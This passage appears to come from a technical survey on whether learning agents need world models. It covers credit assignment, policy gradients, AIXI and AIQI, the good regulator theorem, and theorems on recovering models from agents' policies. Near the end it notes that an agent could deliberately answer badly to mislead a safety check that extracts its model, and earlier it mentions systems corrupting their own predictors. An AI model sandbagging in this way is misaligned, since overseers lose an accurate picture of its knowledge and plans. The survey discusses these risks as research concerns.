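Results in robot control suggest otherwise. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compared MR.Q with Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model, on ten groups of tasks. After 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt on all ten, using much less computation. They conclude that models help mainly by improving the agent's internal features, not by enabling planning.

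A control experiment in the same study weakens this conclusion. A version of MR.Q without the predictive features also matched or beat Newt in all four groups where it was tested, so Newt may simply perform poorly with so little data. Newt's developers evaluated it after 100 million steps. The evidence for predictive features is stronger than the evidence against planning, because MR.Q beat the version without them in three of the four groups. Adding such features to PPO also improved its performance on two simulated robots at every network size tested.

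For agents built on language models, the benefit of an explicit model of the environment varies widely from task to task. *Tycho* (2026) tested agents that write a program to simulate the game they are playing, on 25 unfamiliar games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Three ways of maintaining the program raised the average score by 4.0, 6.3 and 9.4 points over the same agent without one. Only the largest gain was clearly above zero, and the median gain was zero for all three, because on many games the agent scored the same with and without the program.

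## Does learning to act require learning to predict?

Models often let agents learn from less experience, but that doesn't show that agents need them. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski conjectures that some kind of prediction is necessary, because a system that learns to act must take its guidance from a part that learns to predict. Demski later called this the main point of the essay.

### The argument

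The argument has four steps:

1. To learn, a system needs an *update*, a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
2. A learner that predicts gets updates for free. If it gave rain a 30% chance and it rained, the forecast should have been higher.
3. A learner that acts does not. A reward doesn't show which action earned it or what another action would have earned, so the learner can't tell whether to repeat the one it took.
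4. Updates for acting must therefore come from something that already has updates. One part of the system learns to predict, usually the expected return, and another part uses those predictions to improve its actions.

Demski calls the difference between predicting and acting the *gradient gap*. An agent with a single continuous life faces this gap because it might take the critical action at step 12 and see the reward only at step 32. A learner avoids the gap if it can score complete strategies and keep the best one.

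### Policy gradients and evolution

Policy gradients seem to be a counterexample, because REINFORCE improves a policy without estimating expected rewards. Demski accepts that this works on average, even though single updates can move the policy in the wrong direction.

An agent can learn the right action even if most of its updates push the wrong way. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella 10% of the time and gets a return of 51 with it and 49 without it. Both returns are positive, so REINFORCE reinforces whichever choice the agent made. In nine episodes out of ten, the agent leaves the umbrella behind and its weight for taking it moves by −4.9. In the tenth, it takes the umbrella and the weight moves by +45.9. The average is +0.18, so the agent learns to take the umbrella although 90% of its updates push the other way. The first step of Demski's argument is therefore too strong, since updates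 only need to be right on average. The policy's randomness provides the missing comparison between actions by making the agent try both.

Demski replies that the errors cancel only if the agent gets into the same situation over and over, which may take impossibly long in the real world. This is a real drawback, but predictors also depend on recurring regularities. A policy gradient, though, needs repeated experience of similar choices and their rewards, whereas a model can combine facts from different situations, as the maze learners did with walls.

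A commenter whom Demski calls Rohin objected that REINFORCE learns to act without a critic, and that adding one only reduces the data it needs. Demski first answered that REINFORCE relies on dividing experience into episodes. Rohin then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. These weights initially looked to Demski like a crude built-in model of cause and effect.

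But if a punishment arrives every hour whatever the agent does, its effects cancel over time. Each punishment discourages the actions just before it, but over many hours the punishments fall on every option in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. The weights therefore express how much the agent values later rewards, not an assumption about what causes them. Demski concluded that REINFORCE was "a plausible counterexample", but still suspected that it needs recurring situations.

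The essay itself names evolution as another counterexample. Genes that aid reproduction spread without anything having to predict that they will. Demski doubts that a learning agent could copy this, because evolution tests many genomes each generation and gets a result for each, whereas an agent takes one action at a time and sees one result. An animal also cannot learn this way during its life, because selection requires it to die.

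These are good reasons to think that one agent in one life can't learn as a species does. But developers can run an agent many times and keep the changes that score well. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes *direct policy search* as learning a policy from episodes without building a model. Demski calls training in a simulator cheating, because the simulator is already a good model of the environment. That is a fair point about a robot trained in simulated physics, although the model then belongs to the developers, not the robot. It applies less to chess, where the program that runs the games is itself the environment.

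### What a critic predicts

Most common methods do include a predictor, the critic, which Demski thinks is somewhat like a model. But an action value of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or a coin flip between 0 and 1. The value alone doesn't determine where the action leads, so a critic need not be a world model. One commenter pointed out that optimal value functions can determine how a whole Markov decision process behaves, but this requires values for many different goals, as in the corridor agent's table. Even if Demski's argument were sound, it would show only that a learner needs a critic.

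A critic's updates also require more trial and error than the argument suggests, because they correct only the estimates for actions the agent took, and the agent still has to try the others. Moghaddasi's critics predicted returns well but misjudged the effects of individual actions. A critic helps mainly because it can pool what it learns across many episodes and situations.

A system can therefore learn to act without learning to predict, but it usually needs much more experience, as REINFORCE does in the umbrella problem. There are exceptions, because a good policy can be far simpler than an accurate prediction of its results.

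### AIXI and direct policy search

Demski also compares the two approaches in idealised form, with practical limits on computation set aside. The model-based ideal is *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable environment $\nu$ and gives each a starting weight $w(\nu)$. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, its overall prediction is

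$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $a_{1:t}$ are the agent's actions up to time $t$ and $e_{1:t}$ are the observations and rewards it receives. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return under this mixture, assuming that it will also act optimally afterwards. No computer could carry out the calculation in full.

*Optimal Direct Policy Search*, by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, describes the model-free counterpart. Their algorithm lists all possible programs for choosing actions. In each round it tests more programs, gives each more computing time and averages its score over more episodes. It uses the best program for a growing share of the time. They proved that the algorithm's average score approaches that of the best computable policy, but they don't claim that the algorithm is practical.

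Their experiment shows when direct search makes sense. An agent had to cross a grid of 48 squares while seeing only a 0 or a 1 at each step, and its moves had the opposite effect 30% of the time. The best policy was an eight-entry table based on the last three observations, which is much simpler than a description of how good each square is. It was the 128th policy on the list, and the search reached it in round 13.

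Demski still calls the algorithm "incredibly dumb" next to AIXI. Nothing the algorithm observes while testing one policy changes its estimate of another. If each attempt at the lock with the screen were a separate episode, AIXI could use the code it had read, whereas the direct search would keep only the score and go on trying programs. The algorithm's proof also requires episodes that end, so it doesn't cover an agent whose early mistakes have permanent effects.

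Demski sees more promise in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, a report by Schmidhuber that drops the episodes. The agent can change its own policy, including how often it evaluates itself. In a later description of the method, Schmidhuber, in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, explains that the agent undoes any change that has not increased its reward per unit of time. For a single change made at time $v$, the test that Schmidhuber (2017) gives is

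$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v)}{t-v},$$

where $R(t)$ is all the reward received up to time $t$. The average since the change must beat the lifetime average.

Demski's counterexample is an environment in which the reward falls by one point per step. If a change adds $c$ points to every later reward, it passes the test only while $t < 2c$. An improvement worth 10 points per step therefore fails any evaluation after step 20, and the agent discards it. According to Demski, AIXI would have no trouble because it could learn that the decline happens whatever it does.

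The example rules out learning by comparing the periods before and after an action, but it doesn't rule out every method that lacks a world model. Policy gradients compare actions with each other instead, so the decline adds noise but no bias. A baseline would remove this noise, but it would have to predict the decline, which is only a falling line.

AIXI can also fail to learn about actions it hasn't tried. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" set of starting weights under which AIXI strongly expects zero reward forever if it departs from a particular policy. If that policy yields enough reward, AIXI never departs from it and never learns that the expectation is wrong. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that the kind of performance guarantee available for universal prediction can't hold for any agent that acts. These results support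 Demski's view that acting is harder to learn than predicting, but they also show that adding a predictor doesn't remove the difficulty.

Demski asked whether there could be an "AIXI of model-free learning". Kim and Lee have since designed a theoretical one, called AIQI. It considers many hypotheses about its own future returns and weights them by how well they have predicted past returns. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and sometimes a random one. Each return covers a fixed number of steps and is known only after the last step, so AIQI spaces out the returns it learns from and uses only complete ones.

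Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually performs within any chosen margin of the optimum, without episodes or a model of the environment. The proof assumes that one of AIQI's hypotheses is correct about its returns, which is a demanding condition because those returns depend on AIQI's own future behaviour. The theorem also gives no useful limit on how long learning takes.

AIQI shows that general learning in this idealised setting doesn't need an explicit world model, but it still learns by predicting. It also makes worse use of other agents' data than AIXI does. If both watched a random player in the skill-and-luck task, AIQI would rate the two branches equally, because that player does equally well in both. AIXI could work out from the same record that the skill branch is better for a player who makes the right last choice.

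### Protecting the predictor from reward

An actor that depends on a predictor needs it to be accurate, and Demski worries about what happens if reward can change the predictor. A critic trained to make favourable predictions would overrate whatever comes next, so every action would look like a success. Training the predictor only for accuracy would avoid this, but then nothing would direct it towards what matters. In the umbrella problem, it could devote nearly all its effort to predicting coin flips.

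Steven Byrnes's *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) illustrates the danger with a camper called Ned, who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. Suppose his whole brain then changes to make this experience less likely. He becomes less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling or to recognise a spider when he sees one. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this by training much of their sensory processing on prediction alone.

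The example depends on where the reward comes from. If Ned gets a negative reward for seeing a spider, he can avoid it by closing his eyes. But if the negative reward comes from being bitten, closing his eyes makes it more likely, so training on reward would improve his eyesight. Reward can therefore safely shape perception when the agent's own perceptions don't determine the reward, and the danger is greatest for systems that evaluate themselves.

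A predictor can also focus on what matters without being rewarded for predicting good outcomes. A value-equivalent model concentrates on whatever affects rewards, but it gains nothing by predicting higher ones. One commenter on Demski's essay suggested that a person's goals influence where they look, which memories their brain replays and how fast its predictor learns. Each update would still push predictions towards accuracy, but the updates would be larger where accuracy is useful.

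This works only if the learning speed doesn't depend on whether the result is good or bad. Suppose a bet pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the predictor learns ten times as fast from wins as from losses. Its estimate settles at about 0.82 instead of the true average of 0, even though every update moved it towards the actual result. Setting the speed before the result is known avoids this bias. The commenter added that goals should have only partial influence, and Demski replied that it would help if the predictor had information about the actor's goals, because it could then correct for manipulation.

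Demski also objects to the split because a system with one part pursuing reward and another pursuing accuracy looks like two agents with different goals. Byrnes doesn't think this makes the system unstable. A person can happily use a chess program whose only goal is to win at chess, and most people wouldn't want their wishes to affect what they see. In reply to another comment, Demski agreed that the "two agents" description was overdramatic, since an ordinary predictor doesn't plan ways to become more accurate.

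Byrnes expects a dangerous intermediate period when a system is capable enough to corrupt its own predictor but doesn't yet understand why it shouldn't. Demski broadly agrees.

Separate training signals can be useful even where prediction isn't involved. Byrnes gives the example of a young songbird. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that controls whether the bird practises should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, so no single reward would train both well.

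### Learning a model through credit assignment

In *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022), Thane Ruthenis argues that learners tend to end up with a world model whether or not they start with a predictor. Any feedback that improves a learner's behaviour gives it some information about its environment. The further the reward is from the learner's actions, the more of the environment it has to take into account.

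An agent rewarded for keeping a room at 20 degrees has an easy task if it can set the temperature directly. If it controls only the valve on a boiler, the right setting depends on the weather, the windows and how warm the room will be when the heat arrives. A rule that reacts directly to the latest observation will do worse than one that uses a model of the house.

This is a plausible account of why models are useful, but a distant reward doesn't by itself make one necessary. In the umbrella problem, the reward is 101 steps away, but the best policy is still "take it", and nobody could work out what umbrellas do from that policy. The agent needs to know more only when conditions vary in ways that change the best action. Ruthenis acknowledges that some influences cancel out, so a simpler summary is enough.

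Training may also stop before it produces a full model. Ruthenis points out that a rule based on a stand-in for the reward can become established first. If the boiler agent learns to keep the radiator hot and doing so earns most of the available reward, a later rule based on the room's temperature may never gain enough credit to replace the radiator rule.

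## Theorems that competent agents must contain a world model

Ruthenis's argument makes it plausible that training leads to world models, but it isn't a proof. Several theorems instead assume only that an agent performs well, however it was trained, and derive what it must contain. Their conclusions depend on how they define "good performance" and "model".

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early result is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A *regulator* is anything that acts on a system to control an outcome, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The state of the system and the regulator's action together determine the outcome $z$. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

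$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as outcomes become more varied.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state of the system, sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, where the two lead to different outcomes. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by more often choosing the action whose outcome is more common. An optimal regulator can therefore mix only actions that lead to the same outcome, and mixing those doesn't lower the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its actions are a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

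But a function can assign the same action to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Someone who takes an umbrella every day stays dry in any weather, so the outcome never varies. The rule "always take an umbrella" then counts as a model of the weather, even though you can't work out from it how often it rains.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the theorem by replacing entropy with expected utility and allowing for imperfect information. Wentworth warns that an optimal regulator still need not reconstruct the system's state internally, and is only equivalent to one that does. A commenter on the post shows why entropy was a bad measure of success. In the commenter's example, a city's streets fill with garbage unless someone cleans them, and cleaning works only some of the time. A regulator that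 does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so by the entropy measure it qualifies as a good regulator with a model of the city.

### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

A fixed habit fails when a change in conditions changes the best action. Richens and Everitt (2024) base a stronger theorem on this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes a single decision, possibly after observing part of its environment, and receives a utility that depends on both the decision and the environment. It must do well in many altered versions of the environment, and it knows which alteration applies. An alteration might force a variable to a certain value, reverse a signal, or make one of several such changes at random.

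Suppose taking an umbrella is worth +1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, leaving it is worth 0, and it rains on 30% of days. The best choice is to leave it. An experimenter then forces rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone, which makes the chance of rain $q + 0.3(1-q)$. An optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when this passes 50%, at $q = 2/7$. Someone who saw only where the agent switched could solve $q + p(1-q) = 0.5$ for the natural chance of rain $p$ and get 30%. The proof recovers the other probabilities similarly, by finding the mixtures of alterations at which the best decision changes.

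Alterations also reveal what causes what. A falling barometer normally means rain, but a good agent ignores it if somebody pushed the needle down by hand. An agent that knew only the correlation would still take an umbrella. To respond correctly in both cases, an agent has to know that the weather affects the barometer, not the other way around.

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent is optimal under all such alterations, its policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The result has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

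The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, which rules out fixed habits. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This second assumption excludes Markov decision processes in which actions change the state, and therefore most of reinforcement learning. The model the theorem recovers describes how parts of the environment affect each other, but doesn't yet predict where the agent's own actions lead.

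### Goals built from sub-goals

In 2025, Richens and colleagues extended the approach to agents that change their environment and face new goals instead of new conditions. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events such as breaking a vase. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, so the goal and the history so far determine each action.

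The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

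The agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time. This bounds the agent's regret relative to the best policy.

The theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines every transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

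$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a model and a policy. This result covers the third case, deriving the model from the policy and the goals.

### The either-or question

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability $P$ at each attempt, and we want to know $P$. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

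- Move left first, then make 25 attempts and succeed at most $k$ times.
- Move right first, then make 25 attempts and succeed more than $k$ times.

The robot can't change $P$, so after the first move it can only make its attempts. Its first move therefore shows which result it treats as more likely, and we can stop it there. If we repeat the question with increasing values of $k$, an optimal robot switches from right to left near the median number of successes, about $25P$. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of $P$.

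With $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the robot must go right at $k = 11$, because "at most 11" has a chance of 34.5% and "more than 11" has 65.5%. At $k = 13$ the chances are reversed, so it must go left. It can go either way only at $k = 12$, where both chances are exactly 50%. It therefore first goes left at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, making the attempt and getting the specified result, and the first move adds one more. So 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The general bound is looser than the calculation for this particular case:

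| Goal depth | Attempts | Error allowed by the theorem | Largest error in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.033 | 0.004 |

The theorem's figure for depth 51 is close to 0.1, the standard error we would get by counting successes in 25 real attempts.

Depth matters more than the failure rate. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the error at depth 501 is at most 0.1. Over 250 attempts, a bet on the wrong side almost never succeeds unless $k$ is close to the median, so an agent that achieves even a tenth of the best success rate must usually bet correctly. Rare events are harder to recover. For $P = 0.01$, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 51, the permitted error is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the bound.

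### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents don't need such a model if all their goals concern the next step. A robot that must be holding the cup at the next step only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve that. It would choose the same action whether that action worked 90% of the time or 9%, as long as the others worked less often.

The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so a policy is compatible with any transition probability $P$ between 0 and 1. The longer goals avoid this problem because they let the agent bet on either the success or the failure of the same action. Even with a single attempt, the agent's choice of bet can show whether $P$ is above or below one half.

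### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. At goal depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most.

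All of the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are unlikely to be competent at every goal in a large set.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning each learned a model from experience and used it to work out its answers. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

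The recovered models seem to have been about as good as the agents' own. In 10,000 steps, each of the 100 state-action pairs comes up about 100 times, and counting results over 100 trials would estimate a probability of 0.2 with an average error of about 0.03. The recovered models' error also levelled off at about 0.03 as the agents were asked about deeper goals.

### Randomised agents and simpler goals

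Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions and weakens a third. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, but requires their failure rate to be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a fair coin, which would achieve at least half the best success rate and reveal nothing.

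Below that limit, we can check which first move the agent makes more often. The bound for agents that randomise is weaker than for deterministic agents, but it still tightens as depth increases. With $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

The second extension replaces the original goals with much simpler ones. "At most 12 successes in 25 attempts" sounds simple, but in the formal language it is a list of every sequence of successes and failures that qualifies. The two alternatives in the gripper example together contain $2^{25}$ sequences, about 34 million. Cifuentes instead uses goals with just two sequences, such as:

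- Move left first, then succeed at the next attempt.
- Move right first, then fail at each of the next $j$ attempts.

If $P = 0.2$, the first has a chance of 0.2 and the second $0.8^j$. The second chance is 0.21 for seven failures and 0.17 for eight, so an optimal robot goes right at $j=7$ and left at $j=8$. These two choices imply that $P$ lies between about 0.188 and 0.203. More such questions narrow the range further. For goals with up to about $N$ attempts, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log N/N$, which is faster than the original bound. This result covers deterministic agents, and for imperfect ones the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

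### Succeeding without knowing it

The third extension covers partial observability. The agent receives only observations, but its goals still refer to the true states of the environment, so it can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has.

Suppose a robot with no senses is in a building where a lever in one room sometimes turns on a lamp. Its goal is to move left and have the lamp come on at most 12 of the next 25 times it pulls the lever, or move right and have the lamp come on more than 12 times. After its first move, the robot can act at random. It will eventually wander into the room with the lever and pull it 25 times, although it won't know when it has done so. Since there is no deadline, no other policy for these later moves can do better. The robot only needs to choose its first move well, and for that it needs to know whether the lamp usually comes on.

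Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomised agents still holds here, even if every state looks the same to the agent, and discusses why this seems counterintuitive. But the theorem doesn't show how an agent could come to meet its condition. A robot that never sees the lamp can't learn from its own observations how often the lamp comes on. It would have to get that information elsewhere, perhaps from its designers or through rewards from a trainer who can see the lamp.

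If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open which of these probabilities could be recovered when observations are informative but incomplete. Other theorems on partial observability, such as those in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), concern the memory an agent needs.

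Moving at random after the first step is optimal for these bets even when the agent, unlike the blind robot, can see everything. The goals in the original theorem's proof therefore require no skill at planning or navigation after the first choice, although Richens and colleagues describe the theorem as being about agents that pursue goals over many steps. A goal's depth is the number of attempts the bet covers. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, because the agent would then have to trade speed against the chance of success.

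### Does any real agent meet the condition?

No one has shown that a real agent meets the regret bound on these goals, and the agents in the 2025 experiment did not. The bound is very demanding for deep goals, because a slightly wrong model can lead to almost total failure. Suppose an agent believes that the gripper works 45% of the time when the true figure is 50%. Asked to bet on 2,500 attempts with $k = 1{,}200$, it would confidently choose "at most 1,200". That bet has about a 2% chance of winning, while the other has about 98%.

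The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because an agent that reliably wins bets about how often an action works has to know roughly how often it works. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls this class of goals unnatural. An agent could follow ordinary instructions such as "fetch the cup, then close the door" very well without having to compare 12 successes with 13.

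Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs the agent to be competent at only a small subset of the goals up to depth $n$, and that other sets of tasks may work as well. They add that the formal language is a standard way to give instructions to agents, and that some trained agents can already follow new instructions written in it. They also argue that competence is a better starting point than a model because it can be measured. These are good reasons to take the theorem seriously as a test of agents that accept such goals, but they don't show that competence at everyday tasks is enough. We would also still need a set of bets for every transition to recover a complete model.

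*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition by considering only *affordances*, pairs of a state and an action where the action does what it is meant to do. For a robot arm, picking up a block is an affordance if the block is within reach and has nothing on top. An agent competent with these actions has a *partial* world model, which covers the affordances and may leave out everything else.

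The guarantee also allows the agent to miss its regret bound on some tasks. For example, suppose the agent comes within 10 percentage points of the best success rate on at least 90% of tasks, with a depth of 100. The chance that a recovered probability is off by more than about 0.155 is then at most 1.5%. This calculation assumes that failures on different tasks are independent. In practice they are likely to cluster, because an agent that is wrong about the gripper will fail a whole series of tasks that depend on it, so the guarantee may not hold.

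Khetarpal and colleagues also tested partial models in a simulated block-moving task. A language model served either as a full model, which predicted the results of any action, or as a partial model, which first proposed suitable actions and then predicted only their results. With five blocks, searching with the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With seven blocks, the figures were 0.21 and −0.84. Each setting had only four runs. The results suggest that partial models are useful for search, but they don't test the theorem, because no one tried to recover a model from an agent's policy.

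### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The proof therefore supports the claim that what an agent has learned is enough to determine how the world responds to its actions, but it gives no evidence that the agent uses this information to simulate what will happen. An agent could answer every bet about the gripper from a stored list of switching points, one for each number of attempts.

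That list is still a world model by the definition used here, because we can predict the effects of actions from it. We can also extract the information easily, unlike the contents of an encrypted file without its key. For each transition, we need only a few simple questions and some arithmetic, and we don't need to know anything else about the environment's dynamics. If we search for the switching point by repeatedly halving the range, about five questions are enough for 25 attempts.

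The procedure recovers the true probabilities because the theorem assumes that the agent really succeeds. If we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are wrong. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's, also derive beliefs from choices, but they require the choices to satisfy strict rationality conditions and don't establish that the beliefs match the environment.

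An agent may also know more than its policy reveals. It could have a good model but plan badly with it, and so fail the bets. Researchers might then find knowledge inside its network that they would miss if they only asked about its choices.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if it means that a sufficiently general agent must have a world model, but a model-free training method could still produce one, such as the corridor agent's table of distances. The theorem also doesn't compare how much experience different methods need, so it doesn't show that building in an explicit model is the better way to train an agent.

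They also suggest extracting models from capable agents to help people check whether the agents' plans are safe, especially in environments that people don't understand well. Such a model would become more accurate as the agent improved at long tasks. But the method works only if the agent pursues the goals in the questions, so an agent that deliberately chose badly could give a false picture of its environment.

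Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose clouds and rain change together each day. To pursue new goals, an agent only needs to know how its actions affect the probability of each combination of clouds and rain. To adapt if someone removed the clouds, it would also need to know whether clouds cause rain or rain causes clouds, which those probabilities don't determine.

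### Agents with a single task

None of this applies directly to an agent that pursues only one goal. The 2025 theorem relies on comparing the choices an agent makes for many different goals, and an agent trained only to take an umbrella makes choices for just one goal.

Harwood and colleagues calculated how much a single optimal policy reveals. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, all fully visible, and assume that we initially regard every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. If we then learn which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for a known reward that differs between states, we gain exactly

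$$I = n\log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment.

The proof starts with any environment in which policy A is best. Wherever another policy, B, chooses a different action from A, the proof swaps the effects of the two actions. B's actions now have the same effects that A's had before, so B is best in the new environment. Each of the $m^n$ possible policies is therefore best in an equal share of environments, and learning which policy is best rules out all but $1/m^n$ of them.

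For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size used in the 2025 experiment, this comes to about 46 bits. Such an environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them. With two rooms, two buttons and a reward in one room, the optimal policy provides two bits. They show which button in each room is more likely to lead to the reward, but not how likely either is, so they aren't enough to predict what the buttons do.

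How much information a policy provides also depends on what the observer already knows. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an informal account of the result, gives the example of a mouse that always finds the cheese. An observer can tell from its choices which boxes contain cheese only by knowing that it always succeeds. Similarly, "press button 3 in every state" provides the full 46 bits to an observer who knows that the policy is optimal, because the observer can then conclude that button 3 is the best choice in every state. The observer would learn nothing from the same policy in an agent chosen at random.

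Harwood and colleagues extended the result to other starting assumptions that treat all actions alike, but not to agents that are good but not optimal, have memory, or see only part of the environment. Anyone who knows what umbrellas do would not treat the actions in the umbrella problem alike. If we are already certain that taking an umbrella is best, learning that an optimal agent takes one gives us zero bits of information.

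## How reward-trained networks come to represent what they cannot see

Most theorems about world models assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment. An agent with a partial view must also work out the current state from memory, and an ordinary reward doesn't specify what it should remember. Even so, networks trained only on reward often learn to store the hidden facts that matter for their task.

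### Belief states

An agent can summarise its history in a belief state $b$, the probability of each possible hidden state. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the standard rule for updating it after an action $a$ and a new observation $o'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\sum_s P(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

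Here $O(o' \mid s')$ is the chance of observing $o'$ in state $s'$. The inner sum accounts for how the hidden state may have changed since the last step. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states in which the new observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent in a windowless office wants to know whether it is raining. The weather stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.9. An hour ago, the agent gave rain a probability of 0.3. Now a colleague arrives with wet shoes, which happens 80% of the time in rain and 10% of the time in dry weather.

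| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Belief an hour ago | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Belief now, before the colleague arrives | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Multiplied by the chance of wet shoes | 0.272 | 0.066 |
| New belief | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If taking an umbrella is worth +1 in rain and −1 in dry weather, and leaving it is worth 0, taking it now has an expected value of about 0.6. If the shoes had been dry, the probability of rain would have fallen to 0.10, and leaving the umbrella would have been the better choice.

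Once the agent has updated its belief, it can forget the shoes and everything before them and still choose just as well. The belief determines the expected reward of each action and the chance of each possible next observation. The next belief depends only on the current one, the action and the new observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected future reward under any plan, so the same action is best after both. Kim adds that an exact belief state is enough for any reward that depends on the hidden state, so the agent wouldn't need a different memory if the rewards changed.

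Exact beliefs are hard to compute, however. The agent has to know $P$ and $O$, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are very many states. Beliefs also often contain more information than the agent needs. To decide whether to take an umbrella, for example, it only has to know whether rain is more likely than not.

### What memory has to distinguish

An agent acts on its current observation and its memory. If two histories end in the same observation and leave the same memory, the agent will behave the same way after both. If the histories also require different actions, its chances of choosing correctly in the two cases add up to at most 1, so it can't be right 90% of the time in both. An agent that does well in both cases must therefore have a different memory in each.

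Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* turns this argument into a theorem about average performance. The agent bets for or against predictions such as "if I walk to the window, I will see rain". Each prediction specifies a series of actions and an event in the observations that follow. These bets concern only what the agent will observe, whereas the goals in Cifuentes's extension refer to the true states.

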